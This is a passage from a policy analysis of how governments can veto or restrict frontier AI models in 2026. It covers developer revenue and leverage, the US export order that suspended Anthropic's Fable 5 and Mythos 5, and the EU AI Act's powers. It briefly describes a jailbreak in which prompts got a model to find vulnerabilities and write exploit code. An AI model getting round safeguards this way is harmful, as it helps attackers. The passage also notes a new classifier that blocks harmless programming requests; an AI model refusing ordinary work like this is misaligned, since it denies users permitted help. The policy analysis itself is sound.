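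In these cases, the companies were worried about privacy and competition laws, and they acted before an AI regulator or anyone else had forbidden the products. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation for a delay that may have other causes, such as unfinished translations or a shortage of computing power. Still, the cases show that a developer can also wait, an option the simple model leaves out. It can launch elsewhere, learn what the regulator is likely to accept, and apply later if the market still seems worth it.

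Waiting suits a developer best when it has plenty of customers elsewhere. Google and Apple gave up some European revenue for a few months or so, and Google at least used the time to adapt its product. Europeans went without the products in the meantime, so part of the short-term burden fell on the people the rules were meant to protect.

Slaughter and May expect the AI Act to cause similar delays. Meeting some of its requirements will mean changing the model itself, and separate regional models are often too expensive to run. They think companies could therefore delay or withhold features, and perhaps whole products, in Europe, but may make a change worldwide where they can tolerate it.

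If making a separate version for Europe is expensive, that can help or hurt the regulator, because the developer must either comply everywhere or stay out of Europe. Anthropic accepted a watermark everywhere because it was cheap. A more expensive requirement could have kept the model out of Europe if regions were just as hard to separate.

### What developers could lose

The documents that companies publish before listing on a stock exchange are the best evidence of how much each market is worth. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short Chinese news item on its listing documents. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts its total revenue that year at $4.585 billion. Foreign markets together were therefore worth about $1.5 billion, and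 the United States about twice as much.

These figures do not separate out the EU, but they do put an upper limit on its share. If we assume that half of Anthropic's foreign revenue came from the EU, losing that market would have cost the company a sixth of its revenue, or about $760 million in 2025. That would be a large sum to risk to avoid adding a watermark, but too little to justify withholding a model that could earn several times as much elsewhere.

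Anthropic's growth makes even these losses look smaller. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. If a third of revenue still came from abroad, losing every foreign customer would have cost about $5.7 billion that quarter and returned revenue to roughly the previous quarter's level. But revenue from a given country may be growing too. A developer that leaves a market gives up that growth, and a competitor may have taken its customers by the time it wants to return.

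A lost market's revenue also overstates the developer's loss, because every answer from a hosted model uses computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equalled 48 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Rijo reports. Some of this was probably for developing new models, which the company would have to pay for anyway. But with fewer customers it could have bought less of the expensive short-term capacity, or used its machines to serve customers elsewhere. A drug company that loses a market doesn't get this benefit, because it has no comparable shortage of capacity.

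This may change as Anthropic's long-term contracts take effect. By November 2026, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. If it has to pay for those machines whether or not it uses them, losing a large market will hurt it more. A country could therefore have more leverage when computing power is plentiful than when it is scarce, even if its population spends the same amount on AI.

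The number of users in a country is a poor guide to its leverage over an AI developer. In 2025, Anthropic reported that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, far higher than the foreign share of its revenue. The two figures measure different things, since much of Anthropic's income comes from businesses. Eastmoney puts subscriptions at less than a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A country with millions of people on free accounts may therefore have little leverage over the company, which might even save money by losing them.

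Anthropic also made about 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. These partners have their own businesses to protect in many countries, so they may obey a regulator that Anthropic could ignore. Their compliance would reduce leakage among business customers, as pharmacies and insurers do for medicines, but would have less effect on individuals who sign up directly.

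The two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 rely on different markets. MiniMax, which makes consumer apps and general-purpose models, reported that more than 70 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China. Zhipu, which sells mainly to businesses and public bodies, earned most of its revenue at home. Foreign governments could therefore do much more damage to MiniMax than to Zhipu, which depends mostly on China, where it is already under the home government's control.

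Even so, a large foreign share of revenue does not give any one foreign government much leverage over MiniMax. The company's total revenue for those nine months was only about $53 million. A country that accounted for a tenth of it would have brought in about $5 million. MiniMax would have to weigh that against the cost of compliance, and a demanding programme of tests could easily cost more. A hundredth of Anthropic's revenue would cover the same tests many times over.

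A regulator also has no leverage over a developer if the developer's own government has already forbidden it to sell in the regulator's country. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Washington could restrict its dealings with customers linked to China, and that Beijing could limit access to American models in return.

### Why a final refusal uses up the leverage

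A regulator has the most influence while the developer still hopes for approval. In the table's first case, the developer will spend up to 27 on compliance because approval would let it earn 30. Suppose it spends 5 and the regulator then permanently refuses approval. The developer cannot recover the 5, and further compliance will not bring in any revenue. It can either withdraw and earn nothing, or ignore the refusal and earn 3 if there is no penalty.

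After a regulator's final refusal, a developer has no commercial reason to keep the changes it made for that regulator, unless customers elsewhere like them or another government requires them. The developer may remove a safety measure that slows the model down or makes it refuse profitable requests. A final refusal can therefore make the model less safe elsewhere, even if it keeps the model out of the country that refused.

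A conditional refusal preserves more leverage. Suppose the regulator explains what is wrong, and the developer thinks that spending another 4 would give it an even chance of approval. Applying again is then worth 11 (half of 30, minus the 4), well above the 3 it could earn by ignoring the refusal. Drug regulators similarly let a company apply again after fixing the problem.

Defying the regulator can also reduce what the developer earns from its next model. Suppose the developer expects that model to earn 40 in the country, and believes that defiance now would reduce its chance of approval by ten percentage points. The developer would then lose 4 in expected future revenue, more than the 3 it would gain by defying the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell use the same reasoning in their argument about drug companies.

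Frontier developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, so they have frequent reasons to return to the regulator, but only if they expect it to approve some of those models. After several refusals, a developer may decide that the country will never be worth the trouble and stop applying. The regulator can still fine the developer or try to block its service, but it can no longer offer anything in return for cooperation.

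Once it has approved a model, by contrast, the regulator can threaten to withdraw approval. A developer earning 30 a year in the country would lose 27 a year if the regulator did so and a tenth of the revenue continued despite the withdrawal. The threat has to be believable, and businesses that rely on the model may oppose its removal. A regulator could make the threat easier to carry out by granting approval for a fixed period, after which the developer would have to show again that its product is acceptable in order to keep selling it.

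## What can a country do about a model made by its own companies?

A home government can order a developer to stop and prosecute it if it refuses, whereas a host government can only take away the revenue the developer hopes to earn in its market. In June 2026 an order from the United States led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer in the world, and the restrictions lasted 18 days.

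### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

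The executive order also included a clause saying that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still described the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June, well before the framework was due. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company says that the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

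Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the Amazon report, and on 12 June officials called Anthropic.

The two sides disagree about those calls. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never refused to fix anything.

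At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on the company needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, and Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for breaches. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone within hours.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans in the United States, but it covered foreign nationals there as well as customers abroad. That included people such as a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, and some of Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is and a credit card shows where the bank is, but neither shows citizenship.

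American businesses were no easier to sort, since many have foreign employees. Legion LegalTech, an American customer that later sued over the order, had staff in Canada.

The cost of a separate version, S in the earlier model, was prohibitive that evening but would probably have fallen with time. Anthropic could have asked customers for passports, or reopened the models only to organisations that vouched for their staff. Two weeks later the government allowed access for a list of named organisations, which avoided the need to check individuals.

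### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick wrote that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. According to Anthropic, he did not describe the evidence in detail. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

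Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that if a finding like that justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps.

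Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

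On the public evidence, this jailbreak was a weak reason to recall a model worldwide, though the government may have had other, secret evidence. Its general worry about jailbreaks was reasonable, since Anthropic said that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a much broader jailbreak.

Anthropic complained that Commerce had acted without a transparent process set out in law, but it did not object to a release veto as such. Days before the order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky.

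### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

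He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for testing them, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

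The new classifier applied to customers everywhere, so a programmer in Germany got a somewhat more restrictive product because of negotiations in Washington. Similarly, an EU law later led to a watermark for American customers.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as follows:

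- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** allows Commerce to inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

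Commerce can invoke the second provision by sending a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. It has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that these letters normally concern particular customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, although the regulation it cited is about military intelligence in a limited set of countries.

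A more basic difficulty is that users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the department's website in June.

The US government can treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot's answer releases the model's technology. Commerce could reply that a rival can learn a great deal by training its own model on huge numbers of these answers, a practice known as distillation. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from the finished version of a program, and the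 regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Commerce might also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Instructions for a cyberattack, for example, could count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled tool. Rozenshtein finds this arguable and calls the overall legal authority plausible. However, Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, including harmless answers such as recipes and holiday plans, so Commerce would have to show that only a complete ban could keep the dangerous answers from foreigners.

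The government's legal case is strongest for controlling the weights, because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would have stopped some of Anthropic's foreign engineers from working on the models, but it would not have affected ordinary customers. The part of the order that did affect them had the greatest effect, and its legal support was the weakest.

Congress has considered closing this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access to American technology already subject to export rules. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce did not yet have this power.

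Lawmakers also questioned the procedure. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice rules for controlling an emerging technology. Their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Commerce had tested competing models against the same standard. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

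No court has ruled on whether Commerce can treat remote access as an export, so the department could try to do so again. Legion LegalTech sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the president's emergency economic powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's own lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

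### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

While Fable 5 was still switched off, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer.

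OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, the company said publicly that this sort of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day, after the public had waited 13 days.

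The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a developer has to submit, how the government judges it, or which models have gone through the process since.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a further voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the agreement creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of it as "police yourselves". This approach is very different from the government's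 conduct in June, although Commerce gave up none of the powers it had claimed.

### Has the United States created a licensing system?

Three think tanks with different politics have concluded that the government now decides which frontier models Americans may use.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and every later developer knows about both cases. He worries most about abuse. For example, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. Conner accepts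 that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

The libertarian Cato Institute calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. Cato opposes an FDA for AI because it expects any such agency to adapt slowly and be open to political pressure, but it considers the present arrangement worse in some ways. A drug company rejected by the FDA knows which standard it failed to meet and can appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence it had mostly heard about by word of mouth.

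Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants more government vetting. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that a standing government veto is "already the status quo", so the choice is whether to set it up properly. He proposes mandatory testing before release, either by CAISI or by government-licensed private auditors. Any block would be temporary and reversible where possible. He considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for this and suggests at least $100 million a year. He also warns that the White House could pressure CAISI, and that private auditors paid by the companies they inspect might approve too much.

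Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the critics. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer that hears this from the head of export controls is unlikely to see early testing as optional.

Still, "licensing" suggests more of a system than the public record shows. Approval regulation depends on required tests, but American law doesn't require developers to run any before release, and nobody outside the government knows what result would have led it to refuse GPT-5.6. The government has shown that it can stop or reverse a release when it is sufficiently alarmed. This veto is of uncertain legality and lacks the testing regime that makes the FDA's veto informative.

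Developers could prepare for a known test, but if they must instead avoid alarming officials, they may put as much effort into their relations with the White House as into their safeguards. Several observers suspected that Anthropic's bad relations had counted against it. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. GPT-5.5, which Sexton said had similar abilities to Fable 5, faced no export controls. But OpenAI soon faced restrictions on GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

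China has a more regular procedure for its own developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that every AI service open to the public there must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before deployment. More than 700 models had registered by the end of 2025. The reviews cover political content as well as safety, so that number is weak evidence of how strictly China would treat a dangerous model.

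### A worldwide veto without market access

Anthropic's headquarters and managers were in the United States, so the US government did not have to threaten its sales, and the company could not have escaped the order by closing its American accounts. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but obeyed it the same evening.

Foreign governments had no part in the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else.

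Leakage was also close to zero. A VPN was no help, since the servers had stopped answering everyone.

The order was therefore binding in the most demanding sense for two models, but it did not remove the abilities that caused the alarm. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have found the same vulnerabilities with GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 while Fable 5 was unavailable. Mythos 5 was a greater loss, because Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. But its users were the partners Anthropic had chosen to defend software, so the shutdown mostly took it from defenders.

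### Could a developer escape by moving?

A developer that expects more orders like this might consider leaving the country, but it would be hard to take an existing model along. Copying the weights to a server abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a customer's question, so a licence requirement like the one in June would probably block the transfer.

A company cannot easily avoid the export rules by using a foreign subsidiary either. Under those rules, a company incorporated abroad is a foreign person even if an American company owns it, so the parent would need a licence to give it the weights. The June order also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an Irish subsidiary that already had a copy would have needed permission to pass it to a French company or to another Irish one.

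The developer would do better to move before any order arrives and train its next model abroad. It would then need a great deal of computing power, which is scarce outside the United States and China. It would presumably still want American customers, who bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Washington would lose its home-country control over the company, but it would have more leverage through market access than any other host country. Relocation makes more sense for a developer that earns little in the United States.

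Researchers can move more easily than companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite estimates that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers access to their own models. This is an overstatement, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported a prediction by the AI critic Gary Marcus that many Chinese-born researchers would go home. The order lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to test that prediction well.

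### Courts and allies

Courts could limit the veto, but they work slowly. Anthropic's separate lawsuit over the Pentagon's blacklisting concerned decisions made in February and March. About six months later, a judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's record justifying them was "slim". A frontier model may have a successor by then. A judge can suspend an order sooner, but a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate. Anthropic negotiated and got Fable 5 back in 18 days.

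The government also had reasons to settle quickly. A long ban would have hurt a leading American company and made investors and customers doubt other American companies. Rozenshtein expected this pressure to shorten the dispute, and it probably did. A host country that bans a foreign model does not face the same loss, because the revenue belongs to another country's company.

Within two days of the order, the Indian commentator Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that countries needed AI of their own. Responding to similar alarm in Europe, the legal scholar Christakis (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably a response to a security problem and should not be taken for a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He may well be right about the motive, but a European hospital or bank that had built its systems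 around Fable 5 would have lost access to it either way.

The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that customers anywhere could download and run themselves. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser present both as responses to the order. Z.ai could not have built its model in a day, so the order at most changed when the model was released and how it was advertised.

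They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices are one obvious reason. The order may have added to their appeal, but nobody has measured by how much.

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encouraged foreign alternatives to American technologies, including night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. He thinks looser controls are unsafe too, because some exports will always reach hostile countries. The danger of a release veto is that each use persuades more foreign customers to choose models that Washington cannot switch off.

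## What law lets a country refuse a foreign company's model?

The United States could shut down Fable 5 everywhere because Anthropic is an American company. A host country has to base its law on something that happens in its own territory, usually the supply of the model to people there. The EU and China both have laws of this kind that cover foreign developers. The EU can have a model taken off its market after release, whereas China reviews a model before the public can use it. The United States has only proposals for such a law and some older powers that Congress created for other purposes.

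| | What triggers the law | Which foreign companies it covers | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | The first supply of the model on the EU market | Any developer that supplies its model there | Demand documents and access, require changes or withdrawal, impose fines |
| China's rules on generative AI | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Any company that offers one | Refuse registration, have the service blocked |
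| US bills (none is law) | Mainly the release of an advanced model | Depends on what counts as a release in the United States | Block a release or, in one bill, require approval first |

### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act defines this as first supplying the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge (text reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024).

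According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can place a model on the market through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. The Commission also counts some models that a company uses only internally as placed on the market, for example if they are essential to a service it provides to others. This is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

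The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of frontier models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

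The threshold may miss some capable models. Slaughter and May point out that a developer can train a small "student" model on a larger model's answers, and the Commission does not count the computing power used for the larger model. The Commission can still designate the student model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

### Output used in the Union

A second rule covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the Act's introductory text, explains that legislators wanted to stop companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. Without this rule, a European bank could send its customers' data to an overseas contractor, have an AI system there assess the customers, and receive only the results.

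The rule could reach much further than this. Slaughter and May give the example of AI-generated content that someone produces in the United States, India or China and shares on social media in Europe. Under the Commission's transparency guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not by itself make the rule apply. But the law firm finds it unclear how a company could prove that a use was unforeseeable, since banning it in the terms of service may not be enough.

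Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the rule could cover a system that a foreign developer uses only internally, if the developer passes the output to staff in Europe. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so whether the rule applied would depend on what the staff were using the output for.

The output rule applies to AI systems, not to general-purpose models, so it matters less for a release veto than its breadth suggests. A system is a finished product such as a chatbot, and the model is the component that generates its answers. If a developer keeps a model out of the EU, the Commission does not gain the power to withdraw it just because a European reads its output.

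### When another company brings the model in

A developer may exclude Europe from its licence, as Meta did with some of its Llama models, but another company may still build the model into a product and sell it there. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this case. According to the summary in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, in which case the company that brings the model in takes on the provider's duties.

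Suppose an American developer forbids use of its model in the EU, and a Spanish software company builds the model into an accounting program anyway. The Commission can pursue the Spanish company, which has an office and a bank account in the EU. But that company may know little about how the developer trained the model and may be unable to fix a dangerous ability, so its realistic choice is to stop selling the program.

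This gives European companies a good reason not to use models that developers have withheld from the EU, which makes the exclusion more effective. It also gives developers a cheap way to avoid the Act, at least if they expect to earn little in Europe, because adding a sentence to a licence costs much less than running a programme of safety tests.

### The authorised representative

A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. Article 54 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the representative to check that the developer has met its obligations and to keep the technical documents available for ten years. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can write to the representative instead of the developer. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model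 poses systemic risk, so a Chinese company that publishes the weights of a frontier model in Europe also needs a representative.

The representative does little more than give the AI Office someone to contact. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office would then get a useful warning but lose its local contact just as the developer became uncooperative. The developer could not lawfully place another model on the market until it had appointed a new representative.

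The Act also imposes duties on importers and distributors, but the law firm Freshfields notes that these roles exist only for AI systems. The Act therefore has no equivalent of the drug wholesaler for a model that a developer supplies directly through an API.

### Powers to test, withdraw and fine

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

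The Office can first ask for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API and ask for source code.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. If the developer offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

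Under the AI Act, a developer has to notify the Commission about a powerful model but can launch it without waiting for approval. A new drug, by contrast, stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The Commission does have a release veto, but the AI Office has to find a problem and gather evidence while people are already using the model.

The AI Office is also likely to move gradually. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. That is sensible for incomplete paperwork, but it may be too slow for a model that people can use to attack computer systems on the day it comes out.

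The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, far less than the $760 million in EU revenue assumed in the earlier illustration. The company would do better to pay one maximum fine and keep selling than to leave. The fine becomes a serious threat only if the Commission can repeat it or stop the sales.

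For a small developer, the fixed amount matters more. A €15 million fine would be more than a quarter of MiniMax's worldwide revenue for the first nine months of 2025. The fine could be hard to collect, though, because the company is in Shanghai.

### Mythos Preview and the EU

Claude Mythos Preview showed the limits of a law that depends on market entry. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Most were American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). European banks were worried because they could not use Mythos to check their defences and criminals might soon have similar tools.

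By 11 May, after weeks of requests and four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still could not use Mythos Preview. In Europe, only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) cites the institute's finding that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 per cent of the time.

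Britain had no law forcing Anthropic to cooperate. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the British institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". Anthropic may also have wanted to limit the risk of leaks. The Commission would not say in detail how it would keep such a model secure.

One obstacle for the Commission was that its enforcement powers did not start until August. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that the Commission would then "ensure" it received access if needed. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU.

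The other obstacle, which would have remained after August, was that Anthropic had arguably not placed Mythos Preview on the EU market, because it had offered the model to a small group of mainly American partners. The Commission could have argued otherwise if any of them were using it in Europe, since even a free preview can count as placing a model on the market. But a developer that gave a preview only to organisations in the United States, for use there, would have a strong case that the AI Act did not yet apply to it.

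Anthropic had also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026), Regnier argued that the code obliges companies to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe. However, a promise to assess a model's risks does not necessarily entitle the Commission to use the model.

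The power to withdraw a model did not help the Commission in this dispute, because it wanted Anthropic to give Europeans access. The Commission's leverage came from Anthropic's other products, which earned money in Europe, and perhaps from competition, since OpenAI had just offered the EU its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Schaefer reports that the US government opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless told the Commission at the end of May that it would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The US export order came less than two weeks later.

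Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the preview. ENISA may never have used it. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

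ENISA was testing the newer Mythos 5 by 10 September. The EU got access three months after the model's release to selected partners in June, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The AI Office's new powers may have helped, but Washington had also lifted its restrictions by then, and Anthropic had offered access before the powers existed.

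An order like the one in June could also prevent a host country from examining a model. If the AI Office demanded access while the US government forbade Anthropic to give it to foreigners, the company would face a fine in Europe for refusing or criminal prosecution at home for complying. It would almost certainly obey Washington. Anthropic could also withdraw the model from the EU, but European testers would then have nothing to examine.

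### China's review before release

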